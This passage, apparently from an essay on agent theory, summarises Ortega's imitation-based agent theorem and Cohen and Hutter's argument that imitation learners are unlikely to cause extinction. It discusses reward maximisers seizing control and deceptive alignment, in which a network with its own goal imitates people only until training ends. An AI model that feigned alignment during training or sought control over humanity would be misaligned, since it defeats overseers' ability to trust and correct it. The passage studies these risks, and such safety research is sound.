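No computer could run the agent exactly, because the agent would have to consider every possible program. Any real program that predicts or acts will also fail in some computable world. The bound limits the number of mistakes but does not show when they will happen or how serious they will be, and Ortega states that it guarantees neither high reward nor safety.

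The agent can in principle learn to maximise reward if the world keeps presenting decision problems together with their best solutions, but something in the world has to supply those solutions. The theorem therefore supports Ortega's claim that a general theory of agents needn't begin with reward. It leaves Silver and Sutton's question open, because it doesn't explain how an imitator would find a solution better than any it had been shown.

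### Are imitators safer?

Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that an advanced program trained to imitate people would be very unlikely to cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept its extinction if they did, so a program that did both would be an extremely poor imitation. A program that maximises long-term reward has no such limit, because its training favours whatever increases reward, and taking control might do so. The strongest reply is that good imitation during training doesn't show why a network imitates. The network might contain a process with its own goal that imitates people only until training ends, which is known as deceptive alignment. Cohen and Hutter answer that such a process would have no reason to form beliefs about a world beyond its current calculation. They add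 that training would tend to replace it with something simpler, since it contributes only the decision to imitate. They concede that this second point isn't conclusive, because it depends on how the network is built. Their conclusion covers only programs trained purely to imitate, so it would not automatically apply to one that was later trained on rewards.
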